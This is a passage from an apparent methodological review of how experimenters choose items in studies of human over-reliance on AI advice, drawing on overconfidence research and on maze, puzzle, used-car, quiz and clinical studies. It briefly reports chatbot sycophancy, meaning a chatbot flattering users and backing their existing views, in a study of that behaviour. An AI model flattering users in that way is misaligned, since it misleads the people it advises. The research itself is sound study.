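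The review also compared separate studies, which differed in more than their questions. Many of the random sets came from Swedish participants and many of the selected sets from Americans, although the gap appeared among both Swedes and everyone else. Some sets that Juslin and colleagues classed as selected may have been close to random, which would make the true gap larger than they measured. Their result also concerns only one kind of overconfidence. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish overrating one's own performance, which tends to reverse on easy tasks, from being too sure that one's beliefs are exact, which is more persistent. Still, for quiz questions with two answers, item selection explains most of the average overconfidence and about half of the overconfidence on hard questions.

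#### A random sample from the wrong pool

Random sampling helps only if the items are drawn from the right pool. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, report an experiment in which Austrian students judged which of two American cities was larger. Ten students saw random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants. They were right 72.3% of the time and their mean confidence was 70.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. Another ten saw random pairs of cities with more than 400,000 inhabitants. They were right 61.5% of the time and their mean confidence was 73.6%, so they were overconfident by 12.1 points.

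Both sets were drawn at random. The difference arose because the students often chose the city whose name they knew. In the larger pool, a city they recognised was bigger than one they didn't in 77.4% of cases. Among the biggest cities, this fell to 69.3%, while the students recognised more of the names and were more confident. Each group had only ten people, but the gap in overconfidence was almost 14 points. In a reliance experiment, items drawn at random from a benchmark could mislead in the same way if the benchmark is harder than the questions users ask, or hard in different ways.

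### Hindsight and the weighting of cues

The choice of items also affects hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe, once they know an answer, that they would have got it right. The psychologist Anders Winman told people the answers to questions such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy, and asked what they would have answered without being told. Dhami and colleagues report that 42% of the selected questions produced the bias, compared with 29% of those built from randomly drawn countries. Of 20 participants, 14 did better in hindsight than in foresight on the selected questions, but only three did on the random ones. In a later experiment with up to 300 questions per person, the bias disappeared when the same people answered random questions both before and after learning the answers.

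Dhami and colleagues found less agreement among studies of how people weigh cues. They list nine that compared artificial cases with real or realistic ones, and call the results mixed. In one, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. Each expert seemed to use between nine and eleven features when rating 64 invented pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when rating photographs of eight pigs two months later. This result is weaker than it looks, because a statistical model fitted to eight photographs can hardly detect more than a few features. In a study of shopping centres, more features mattered in real cases (ten) than in invented ones (four). Family doctors weighed patients' symptoms in much the same way in both conditions.

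This difference may arise because overconfidence and hindsight bias are both measured against correct answers, so they change directly when cues fail more often, whereas the features people attend to need not change. Over-reliance is also measured against correct answers, so it should be among the results that depend most on the choice of items.

### From city populations to AI advice

Someone who asks an AI for help usually can't check the answer directly. They can judge whether it is correct from cues such as whether it is fluent and detailed, whether the AI says it is sure, and how often the AI has been right before. These cues can be useful without being reliable.

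How useful a cue is depends on how often the AI is right, as well as on how it writes. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of its right answers that sound confident, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that do. The chance that a confident answer is right is then

*V* = *a* *p* / (*a* *p* + *b* (1 − *p*))

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time in ordinary use, and 80% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones sound confident. Then 95% of its confident answers and 75% of its hesitant ones are right.

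A user of this AI can accept its answer or solve the problem herself, which she does correctly 85% of the time. Her best policy is to accept confident answers and ignore hesitant ones. Suppose she has learned to do this, and three experimenters each test her with 100 items. The first draws a random sample of the answers the AI gives in real use. The second includes 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and draws the wrong ones at random from all the AI's errors. The third also includes 50 of each, but selects wrong answers that all sound confident.

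| Items | AI accuracy | Advice she follows | Followed advice that is right | Over-reliance rate | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of use | 90% | 76% | 95% | 40% | 92% |
| Half errors, drawn at random | 50% | 60% | 67% | 40% | 74% |
| Half errors, all confident | 50% | 90% | 44% | 100% | 49% |

She behaves the same way each time, but the AI raises her accuracy from 85% to 92% in everyday use and lowers it to 49% in the third experiment, where she follows every piece of wrong advice.

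The table also shows a difference from the research on overconfidence. The over-reliance rate is calculated only from cases where the advice is wrong, so it stays at 40% when the experimenter merely adds errors and rises only when those errors are more convincing than usual. The rate would also change if people changed their habits as errors became more frequent, but whether they do is a separate empirical question.

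Systematic design can weaken the cues even when nobody picks misleading items. An experimenter who wants to separate the effects of confident wording and correctness might show equal numbers of right and wrong answers in confident and hesitant versions. This design can show whether wording influences people, but in the experiment, confident and hesitant answers are each right half the time. Participants who pay attention to wording, as a sensible user of the real system would, therefore gain nothing by it.

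The AI's past record is also no longer a useful guide to its accuracy on the items when the experimenter adds errors. The participant described earlier, for example, expected an AI to be right 90% of the time but saw items on which it was right only 60% of the time.

#### A test of the prediction

If this account is right, people should follow AI advice about equally often when it looks equally good, whether the experimenter selected the items or drew them at random. But the advice they follow should be right less often in the selected set. Similarly, people in the overconfidence studies were equally sure about both kinds of questions but less accurate on the selected ones.

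An experimenter could test this by copying the study of German cities. They would first collect a large log of questions people have asked one AI system, along with its answers, and establish which answers were right. One group of regular users sees a random sample of the log, and a second group sees a set in which half of the answers are wrong. For each item, participants state how likely the AI is to be right and then decide whether to use its answer. They get no feedback, so they have little chance to adapt to the new error rate. Other people rate how fluent and how confident each answer sounds, so that the experimenter can compare answers that sound alike.

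If the user in the table has learned the right probabilities, her estimates of the chance that the AI is right will average 90% on the random sample, which is correct. On the two sets where half the AI's answers are wrong, her estimates will average 87% and 93%, although the AI is right only 50% of the time. If people instead simply trust AI too much, their estimates will be too high on the random sample as well.

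The hotel-review experiment and the study of tutors can't decide between these explanations, because each used a single error rate for all its participants.

Griffin and Tversky's objection would apply to the new experiment too, because the AI does worse in the selected set and people might overrate any adviser that does badly. The experimenter could test this by including a subject on which the AI really is weaker. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of cooking questions and 70% of tax questions. The experimenter draws the tax questions at random but includes enough errors among the cooking questions to lower the AI's accuracy to 70% there too. Users who have learned how far to trust the AI on each subject will estimate its accuracy about correctly on the tax questions and overestimate it on the cooking questions. If they overestimate it equally on both, the cause is more likely to be the difficulty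 of the questions than how they were selected.

Their theory of strength and weight suggests also comparing confident answers from an unproven system with hesitant answers from a proven one. A confident tone makes an answer seem like strong evidence, while a long record of right answers gives that evidence weight. If people neglect weight, they will overrate the confident answers and underrate the hesitant ones, even when the items are chosen at random.

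The random sample would have to be fairly large. With 100 items and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the AI's accuracy in the sample could differ from its true accuracy by about six percentage points. With 400 items, the margin is about three points. No participant needs to see all the items.

### Where the analogy weakens

According to Hoffrage and Hertwig, people's confidence will be accurate only if they have learned roughly how valid the cues are and the experimenter's questions preserve those validities. German students judging German cities plausibly met the first condition, because they had heard about these cities for years and large cities tend to stay large. Users of AI have had less time to learn how valid their cues are, and AI systems change faster than cities do. For example, someone may learn that a chatbot hedges when it is likely to be wrong, but the next version may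 sound equally sure of every answer.

Other users may never have learned valid cues. A clear and detailed explanation of a tax rule is a fairly good sign that a human writer knows the subject, but a language model can write just as clearly about a rule that doesn't exist. People who apply the same cue to the model will trust it too much from the start, and they will correct this only if they find out about its mistakes, which they often don't. For example, a person who gets the wrong date for a battle from a chatbot may never learn that it was wrong.

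In either case people will over-rely on AI even when the items are a perfectly random sample of real use, so the choice of items won't explain the result. This limits what we can conclude about AI from the overconfidence research, which shows that selected items can make well-adapted people look biased, but not that users of AI are well adapted. The case for random items doesn't depend on users being well adapted, because an experimenter who uses only selected items can't find out whether they are.

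Participants may also expect to be tricked. After each block of 50 questions, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked the students how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' estimates were only about one too low, although their confidence in single answers had been far too high. On the city questions, their estimates were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the students were used to quizzes, which are usually harder than random questions. Participants in an experiment on AI advice may likewise suspect that someone has planted errors. They would then follow the AI less than they do at home, so even an experiment with a random sample of items would underestimate their usual reliance.

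The most serious limit of representative design is that it can miss rare errors. It measures how well people do overall, and people can do well overall while being unable to catch one dangerous kind of mistake. If a medical chatbot recommends a harmful dose once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 500 answers will probably include no such case. A researcher who wants to know whether users would notice these answers has to include them deliberately.

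Selected errors can also show how people judge advice. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) defend the study of errors on this ground in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. The same mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, and this error shows that people use haze to judge distance. Similarly, if people accept a wrong answer when it is fluent and reject it when it is clumsy, we learn that fluency influences them. This experiment can't show whether they would be better off ignoring fluency, because that depends on how often fluent answers are right in ordinary use.

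### What it costs to sample situations

Hogarth considers representative situations harder to obtain than representative participants. An experimenter can usually recruit people of the right kind, but sampling situations requires defining the conditions the result should apply to, and there is rarely a complete list of situations to draw from. He concedes that random sampling is impossible in most cases. Researchers then have to use their judgment to assemble something like a quota sample, deciding how many situations of each kind to include.

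He also describes an easier version of Brunswik's walks across the campus. To learn how much feedback people get on their decisions, he contacted 34 students and business executives by mobile phone, up to four times a day for up to two weeks, and asked about the decisions they were making. This produced about 1,200 decisions that no experimenter had chosen. A researcher could contact chatbot users in the same way, ask how sure they are that the chatbot's last answer was right and whether they plan to act on it, and check the answer later. Checking the answers would probably take most of the effort, since the questions could be about anything.

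Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, proposed that experimenters could invent their cases as long as the cues kept their real-life validities and correlations. In a study of AI advice, that would mean measuring how often right and wrong answers sound confident in ordinary use, and building the items to match. Hammond's followers often skipped this step. Dhami and colleagues examined 143 studies of how people weigh cues, about half of them by researchers in Brunswik's tradition. When those researchers used invented cases, they often failed to reproduce important features of the environment to which they wanted to generalise.

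## Picking hard or misleading items: when it is right and what it hides

Brunswik would have wanted reliance experiments to sample their items from real use, but few do. Experimenters usually pick the items themselves, often for a good reason. But their choice can change the over-reliance rate by tens of percentage points even if people treat the advice in the same way.

### Why experimenters pick their items

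Experimenters often pick hard items to avoid a ceiling effect, in which people solve nearly everything alone and all interfaces look equally good. The studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used difficult puzzles and law-school questions for this reason.

Accurate systems also make too few errors to study with a small random sample of items. DCNet, one of the two AI models in the puzzle study, was 87.9% accurate, so a student would need to solve about 33 random puzzles, on average, to see four errors. The researchers instead selected the puzzles so that students saw four errors in ten.

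The advice must also be worth weighing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the right exit from a maze with help from an AI. In pilot tests, people working alone succeeded 83.5% of the time, so the researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%. Participants could have done well by copying every answer from a much better AI or by ignoring a much worse one.

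Deliberate selection also makes sense for errors that are dangerous but so rare that a random sample could miss them, such as a hospital warning system's failure to flag a deteriorating patient.

However, when Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers for *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, they found that researchers often neither justified their choice of task nor said how far the results would generalise. Researchers often seemed to choose tasks for which data was available. Many experiments had people predict whether a defendant would reoffend, because datasets on this were popular and easy to obtain. Few studied hiring, despite public concern about AI in that field, because there were few datasets. Some participants had to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a threshold that came with an old dataset and that inflation had since made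 arbitrary.

### How they do it

One method is to filter items by how hard people find them. Vasconcelos and colleagues generated mazes by computer in three sizes and asked six crowd workers to solve them without help. They kept a small maze only if all six workers solved it, and a medium or large one only if at least one worker failed. Six workers are too few to separate easy mazes from hard ones reliably. If 90% of people can solve a maze, there is a 53% chance that all six workers will solve it and a 47% chance that at least one will fail. In this study, the size of the maze probably affected difficulty more than the filter did.

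Another method is to fix the number of AI errors. For the puzzles and the law-school questions, the researchers first collected the models' answers to a pool of candidate items, then chose ten items so that the AI was right on six. They didn't alter the answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* applied the same method to used-car advertisements. GPT-5.1, a language model, judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high, and three car experts supplied the correct verdict. The researchers then chose 64 advertisements so that the model was right on three out of every four.

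An experimenter can instead fix the number of disagreements. In the first puzzle study, students answered before they saw the AI's answer, and each block of eight puzzles ended early once a student had disagreed with the AI four times. The 27 students produced 206 disagreements out of a possible 216. Students who often disagreed with the AI therefore saw fewer puzzles, so they had less weight in any average over all puzzles.

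The third method is to write false advice. In the maze experiments, the researchers simulated the AI and chose which exits it would recommend. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, did the same with photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The researchers simulated the AI to control what kind of errors it made and how often.

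| Task | Participants | Source of items | Source of advice | AI accuracy in the study | AI-wrong items each person saw | Distinct AI-wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 100 | Hard puzzles from the RAVEN benchmark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DCNet | 60% | 4 of 10 | 4 for each type of AI support |
| Law-school questions | 80 | Hard LSAT questions | ChatGPT-5 | 60% | 4 of 10 | 4 |
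| Small and medium mazes | 170 | Computer-generated, filtered by difficulty | Simulated | 80% | 6 of 30 | at least 6 |
| Large mazes | 170 | Computer-generated, filtered by difficulty | Simulated | 80% | 3 of 15 | at least 3 |
| Used-car prices | 240 | Real advertisements from a German website | GPT-5.1 | 75% | 4 of 16 | 16 |
| Meals | 199 | Photographs of meals with one clearly starchiest ingredient | Simulated | 75% | 6 of 24 | at least 6 |

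The last column matters as much as the number of participants. In the study of used cars, a statistical model separated differences between participants from differences between advertisements. The share of prices judged correctly hardly varied between participants but varied a lot between advertisements. If people judge an average advertisement correctly 65% of the time, the model implies about 82% for one a standard deviation easier and about 42% for one a standard deviation harder. Some of this spread arises because the model pooled advertisements where the advice was right with those where it was wrong. Even so, a different set of advertisements could have changed the results more than a different group of participants.

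### What difficulty does to the over-reliance rate

Hard items raise the over-reliance rate even if people don't become more gullible. Suppose 100 people receive wrong advice on an easy question that 90 of them can answer, and another 100 receive wrong advice on a hard question that only 20 can answer. If people who know the answer switch to the AI's answer 20% of the time, and people who don't know it accept the AI's answer 90% of the time, 27 people will follow the wrong advice on the easy question and 76 on the hard one.

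| Out of 100 people given wrong advice | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Know the right answer | 90 | 20 |
| Know it but follow the AI | 18 | 4 |
| Don't know it and follow the AI | 9 | 72 |
| Over-reliance rate | 27% | 76% |

The over-reliance rate almost triples on the hard items, while the number of right answers lost to the AI falls from 18 to 4. So a set of hard items can make people look very dependent on an AI that does them little harm, because they had few right answers to lose. RSR, the share of knowledgeable people who keep their answer, is 80% in both cases.

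In practice RSR would probably fall as well, because hard questions also make people doubt their own correct answers. In the first puzzle study, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81.8% of the time after giving their own answer the lowest confidence rating, and 35.9% of the time after giving it the highest.

The room for harm varies widely across published studies. In the meal study, people without AI found the starchiest ingredient in 49% of the questions on which the AI was wrong. With the AI's suggestion and an explanation, people found it in 8%, a drop of 41 percentage points. In the second puzzle study, students who worked alone solved 25% of the puzzles, so those who got wrong advice probably had far fewer right answers to lose.

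Looking only at the AI's errors in the meal study would hide the fact that the AI helped people overall. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 42% of the time alone and 56% of the time with the AI and an explanation. The researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 75%, and at that level it improved people's overall results even though it made them much less accurate on the quarter of questions it got wrong.

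Buçinca and colleagues also tested cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept advice. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. When the advice was wrong, these participants found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% with explanations alone and 49% without AI.

An experimenter can also end up with hard items by choosing a hard task. Lai and colleagues point out that people are little better than chance at detecting deceptive text. They warn that a harder task may raise people's baseline reliance on the AI, so the results may not apply to tasks that people do better than the AI.

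#### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied difficulty to find out when explanations help. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if following it takes much less effort than solving the problem. They thought earlier experiments had found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much work as answering the question.

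In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes by choosing among four exits. Half solved small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), and the other half solved large ones (50 by 50). Some saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its path highlighted. Everyone first practised, with feedback, on mazes where the AI was wrong as often as it would be later, so they had some chance to learn its error rate, though nobody told them what it was.

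Without explanations, people over-relied on the AI more in medium mazes than in small ones. Explanations that highlighted the path made no clear difference at either size, but they reduced over-reliance in large mazes by an estimated 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). If the researchers had used only small mazes, they would have concluded that explanations don't help.

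The later experiments varied effort and reward in other ways. Spelling out the path in words ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than highlighting it. A group of 114 people over-relied less when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. Another 76 people valued explanations more when the mazes were harder or the explanations easier to follow. These results support the claim in the paper's title that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the researchers needed hard items to show it. How often explanations reduce over-reliance at work depends on how often people's problems resemble a large maze with a highlighted path.

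#### The puzzles and the law-school questions

The second puzzle study also used difficult items, but explanations did not help. It split 100 science and engineering students into five groups of 20 and paid them 10 shekels for each right answer. One group had no AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced it, or a probability for each option. The law-school study had 80 students in four groups, all of which had AI. Its explanations came from ChatGPT-5 or from people, mainly the publishers of an exam guide.

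| Task and type of support | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation by Claude | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law school, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law school, explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law school, explanation by people | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
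| Law school, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Correcting wrong advice here means finding the right answer, so the table doesn't show how often students followed the AI's errors.

On the law-school questions, three of the four groups scored below the 60% they would have got by copying the AI every time, because they rejected a lot of correct advice. Without unaided answers, we can't tell how much harm the wrong advice did.

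For the puzzles, the researchers chose ten items separately for each type of support so that every AI would have the same score. The groups may therefore have solved different puzzles, as well as seeing different wrong answers.

The benefit of probabilities also depends on which errors the experimenter picks. DCNet often spread its probabilities across several options, which warned students that it was unsure. ChatGPT-5 often gave its answer a very high probability even when it was wrong. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% under a rule that used DCNet's answer when its first choice led the second by more than ten percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. But if the experimenter had instead picked four errors that DCNet made with high confidence, the rule would have accepted all four.

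### Errors that experimenters invent

Human-computer interaction researchers call a simulated system a Wizard of Oz. Simulating the system lets the experimenter control the errors and saves the work of building a model. Lai and colleagues list 11 experiments that used this method, but they warn that real models behave in complex ways that are hard to imitate, and that a poor imitation weakens the results.

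Invented errors can be too easy to spot. In the maze experiments, whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Anyone who followed the highlighted line would find the mistake, so an explanation always contained proof of the error. When the researchers coloured the part of the path after the wall blue, over-reliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version. Language models don't reliably expose their errors like this. Claude's explanations of the visual puzzles gave reasons for wrong answers too, and students who read them corrected only 16.2% of the errors. This may be one reason explanations reduced over-reliance on large mazes but not on hard puzzles.

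Invented errors can also be too hard to spot. In the meal study, the simulated AI failed to recognise the starchiest ingredient and then recommended a sensible replacement for the next starchiest. The advice looked coherent, and only someone who compared the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph would notice the omission. A real image-recognition system might sometimes have made this error, but it might also have named foods that weren't on the plate, which participants would have noticed more easily.

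Using a real model doesn't completely solve the problem, because experimenters shape its output too. When Claude had trouble counting the shapes in a puzzle, the researchers added the correct counts to its instructions. This may have removed errors that students could have caught by counting. In the used-car study, software checked the length and wording of GPT-5.1's explanations and requested new ones if they broke the rules. The overall explanation was not allowed to mention any conflict between the photographs and the technical details.

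None of these studies compares invented errors with a model's own. An experimenter could do so by collecting questions that a model got wrong and showing all participants the same wrong answers. Half would see the model's explanations, and the other half explanations written by the researchers. If the two groups followed the wrong answers equally often, simulated advice would be a reasonable substitute for the model's own advice on that task.

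Participants may also not believe that a simulated AI is an AI. In *The AI that wasn’t*, a draft blog post, Collins (2025) objects that researchers in this field often deceive participants in ways that experimental economists would not accept. People who suspect a trick may behave differently, and those who discover one may distrust later experiments, which matters because many crowd workers take part in study after study. Collins suspects that many participants in the past decade didn't believe the AI they were shown was real, but he has no data on how many. Experimenters could find out by asking participants at the end.

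In a 2022 study, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a real AI model was 85% accurate, and picked the practice items so that its accuracy on them matched that figure. Its accuracy on its test data was 66.5%. They said openly that they wanted to induce excessive trust. The study can therefore show what people do after being misled about an AI, but it provides little evidence about whether people trust AI too much of their own accord.

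### Selection that makes a useful cue useless

The used-car study tested whether people use agreement between two sources of evidence as a sign that the AI is right. GPT-5.1 judged each price three times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. All 240 participants saw the overall verdict, and half of them also saw the two separate ones. Half of each group also read explanations.

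When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow the overall verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing them made almost no difference when the verdicts disagreed.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographs and details agree** | | |
| Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Photographs and details disagree** | | |
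| Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The researchers selected the advertisements so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases. If the AI had been right more often when the verdicts agreed, they couldn't have separated the effect of agreement from the effect of better advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that visible agreement persuades people.

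The experiment does not show that people are wrong to be persuaded. In ordinary use, an AI might be right 90% of the time when its separate verdicts agree and 60% of the time when they disagree, so trusting it more when they agree would be sensible. The paper acknowledges that disagreement can predict errors in deployed systems, and that this design can't show whether people would treat disagreement as a warning. As in the research on overconfidence, a habit that works well elsewhere can look like a bias when the items are carefully balanced.

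The habit even helped in this experiment. Showing the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on the advertisements where those verdicts agreed, because most of the advice was right. Across all conditions, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of their judgments and accepted wrong advice in 15.3%. The most accurate group, which saw the separate verdicts with explanations, was right 66.9% of the time, whereas copying every overall verdict would have scored 75%.

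People also seemed to reject wrong advice more often when the photographs and details pointed in different directions (46.5%) than when they pointed in the same direction (31.2%). This comparison rests on 960 judgments, but only eight advertisements of each kind came with wrong advice. When the researchers treated the advertisements as the sample, the difference could have been due to chance.

### Stress tests with selected cases

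Joint Activity Testing is a method for testing an AI tool together with the people who will use it. The testers choose some cases on which the AI does well, some on which it does moderately well and some on which it does badly, and report human performance separately for each group. The method's developers describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary on a study they had published in npj Digital Medicine a month earlier.

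In that study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. They rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10 under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes that highlighted relevant vital signs, and with both. Good performance meant high concern for patients who later needed emergency attention and low concern for the others.

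Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI. A drop of 100% presumably means that they no longer distinguished the two at all, and a larger drop that they were more worried about the wrong patients. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, while notes alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

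The AI did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it, and its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those cases too. This is more worrying than over-reliance on a puzzle that hardly anyone can solve, because participants could judge these cases well on their own. According to the developers, participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and their errors did not come from a lack of effort.

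The developers conclude that AI makes people slightly better or much worse. The "much worse" result may depend on the cases, since people who do well on a case without AI have a lot of room to get worse. The figures also describe the best and worst AI performance among the ten cases, so typical results lie in between. Because almost the whole sample was students, the study provides less evidence about experienced nurses.

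A test like this can justify action even if nobody knows how common such cases are. If nurses stop worrying about a deteriorating patient when the tool shows a low risk, a hospital can change the display, train staff on such cases or require a second check. It can also compare two versions of the tool on the same misleading cases. But it can't tell from ten selected cases whether nurses will do better or worse with the tool over a year, because that also depends on how often the tool misleads them. To estimate the overall effect, the hospital would need the tool's error rate in use and a way to combine it with the test results.

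A bad result is also easier to interpret than a good one. If nurses follow a misleading prediction on one realistic case, the hospital knows it has a problem. But nurses who catch every error in ten cases might still be fooled by a kind of error the testers left out.

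## Drawing items at random or from real use: what is gained and lost

To find out how much harm an AI system does in ordinary use, an experimenter needs items that nobody picked for their effect on people. These can come from a benchmark, which is a ready-made set of test questions with known answers, or from records of what people asked an AI system and what it answered. The experimenter can also run a trial during ordinary work and use the cases as they arrive.

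### A random sample of exam questions

*Adjust for Trust* sampled ten sequences of 30 problems for each version of its task and assigned each participant to one sequence at random. Chance also determined when the simulated AI was wrong. For each problem, the AI drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% and was right with that probability. A second, overconfident AI was right less often than its stated confidence implied. In the sampled sequences, the two AIs were right 71% and 64% of the time, so participants saw roughly nine or eleven errors in 30 problems.

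With this procedure, nobody can choose especially tempting errors for the experiment. Using ten sequences also limits the effect of any one order. Order matters because participants learned the right answer after each problem and could lose trust after several AI mistakes in a row. Doctors in the study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

However, the pool of questions was neither drawn at random nor taken from real use. For the lay participants, the researchers started from ARC, a benchmark of more than 7,000 multiple-choice questions written for school science exams. They read through it and kept 39 questions that seemed challenging but free of jargon. They also cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. Unless questions repeated within a sequence, each participant saw 30 of the 39, so chance had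 little effect on which questions they saw. The doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from a pool of 55 cases covering eleven conditions.

Even a random draw from all 7,000 questions would represent only school science exams. An exam question contains the information needed to answer it and has one agreed answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax bill may leave out an important detail and get a fluent answer to a slightly different question. When an exam question has only two answer options, anyone who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's answer to an open question still has to find a better answer, and may settle for the chatbot's. But people know more about their own affairs than about how DNA encodes amino acids, which should help them notice mistakes. Exam questions could therefore give an over-reliance rate that is too low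 or too high for real use, and a larger sample of them wouldn't show which.

### Borrowing a whole set of tasks

An experimenter can also avoid choosing the tasks by using someone else's list. Conlon and Schwardmann did this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) to study sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. Many people fear that sycophantic advice pushes users further in the direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann took 30 decision tasks from an earlier study, omitting only one, and gave each of 1,510 participants ten at random. The tasks ranged from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger.

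Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without AI, their average choices were about one standard deviation apart, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without AI.

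The large number of tasks made this result much more convincing. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. In the only task with even weak statistical evidence of divergence, participants said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, and one such result in 30 tasks could easily be due to chance. An experimenter who had studied only the coffee task might have reported that AI causes divergence. Most researchers would have believed it, since 82% of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted divergence. Experts who expect divergence might also unintentionally choose tasks that seem likely to show it.

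The conclusion is still limited to the kinds of decision that economists study, because experts in behavioural and experimental economics proposed most of the tasks in the pool. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that politics or personal conflicts might turn out differently. Convergence also doesn't measure over-reliance, because most of the tasks have no right answer. On the tasks that have one, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

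### Low rates in a quiz tournament

Test items can be unrealistic even when the setting is realistic. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a live quiz competition in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI teammates. On the relevant questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer. Teams that were right at first switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. When teams were wrong at first and the AI could have helped, they missed the opportunity 3.9% of the time.

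These low rates do not show that over-reliance is rare when people use AI for something they care about, because the questions were adversarial. The question writers followed a method for making questions hard for both people and AI, and the rounds had themes that targeted known weaknesses, such as wordplay and reasoning about time. An AI picked at random from a team's two was right 59% of the time. Such questions should make it easier to mislead people, so the low rates need another explanation.

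Much of it lies in what the researchers counted. Their appendix breaks the results down by whether the AIs agreed with the team:

| Situation | Cases | Teams that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Team right at first** | 666 | 1.7% |
| At least one AI agreed with the team | 604 | 0.5% |
| Both AIs contradicted the team | 62 | 12.9% |
| **Team wrong at first, help available** | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team unsure of its answer | 820 | 1.1% |
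| Team confident of its answer | 178 | 16.9% |
| One AI agreed with the team's wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |

In nine out of ten cases where a team was right at first, at least one AI supported its answer, so there was little pressure to change. When neither AI supported the correct answer, teams were misled about one time in eight. That figure is closer to what other reliance experiments measure, though it is based on only eight mistakes. Most teams that started out wrong were unsure of their answer and had little reason to defend it. The counts are also somewhat uncertain, because the 666 and 998 cases shouldn't overlap but add up to more than the 1,440 answers in the dataset.

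Several features of the tournament probably lowered the rates further. The players were experts, discussed each answer with teammates, and committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. They chose their AI teammates and could watch them play in earlier rounds. Over the tournament, they became much better at picking the right AI when two of them disagreed. Quiz answers are also often easier to recognise than to recall. Someone using one chatbot alone, on an unfamiliar subject, has almost none of these advantages. Every match combined these features, so Gor and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed.

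### Trials with ordinary cases

In some recent trials, researchers used cases as they arose in everyday work. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an AI tool in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics revise their plans for patients after feedback from a language model. The research organisation METR (2026) reported on programmers who did some of their own tasks with AI and some without.

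| | Clinics in Kenya | Clinics in Nigeria | Software projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,347 patients | 660 patients | More than 800 tasks |
| AI errors | 4.2% of 1,000 reviewed outputs were unsafe or inappropriate | Advice on tests and drugs was as likely to move plans away from a physician's as towards it | Not measured |
| Outcome | Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without | Physicians found errors in 64% of plans before AI feedback and about as many after it | Tasks took 18% less time with AI for one group and 4% less for another, but both could be chance |

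#### Kenya: the overall effect on patients

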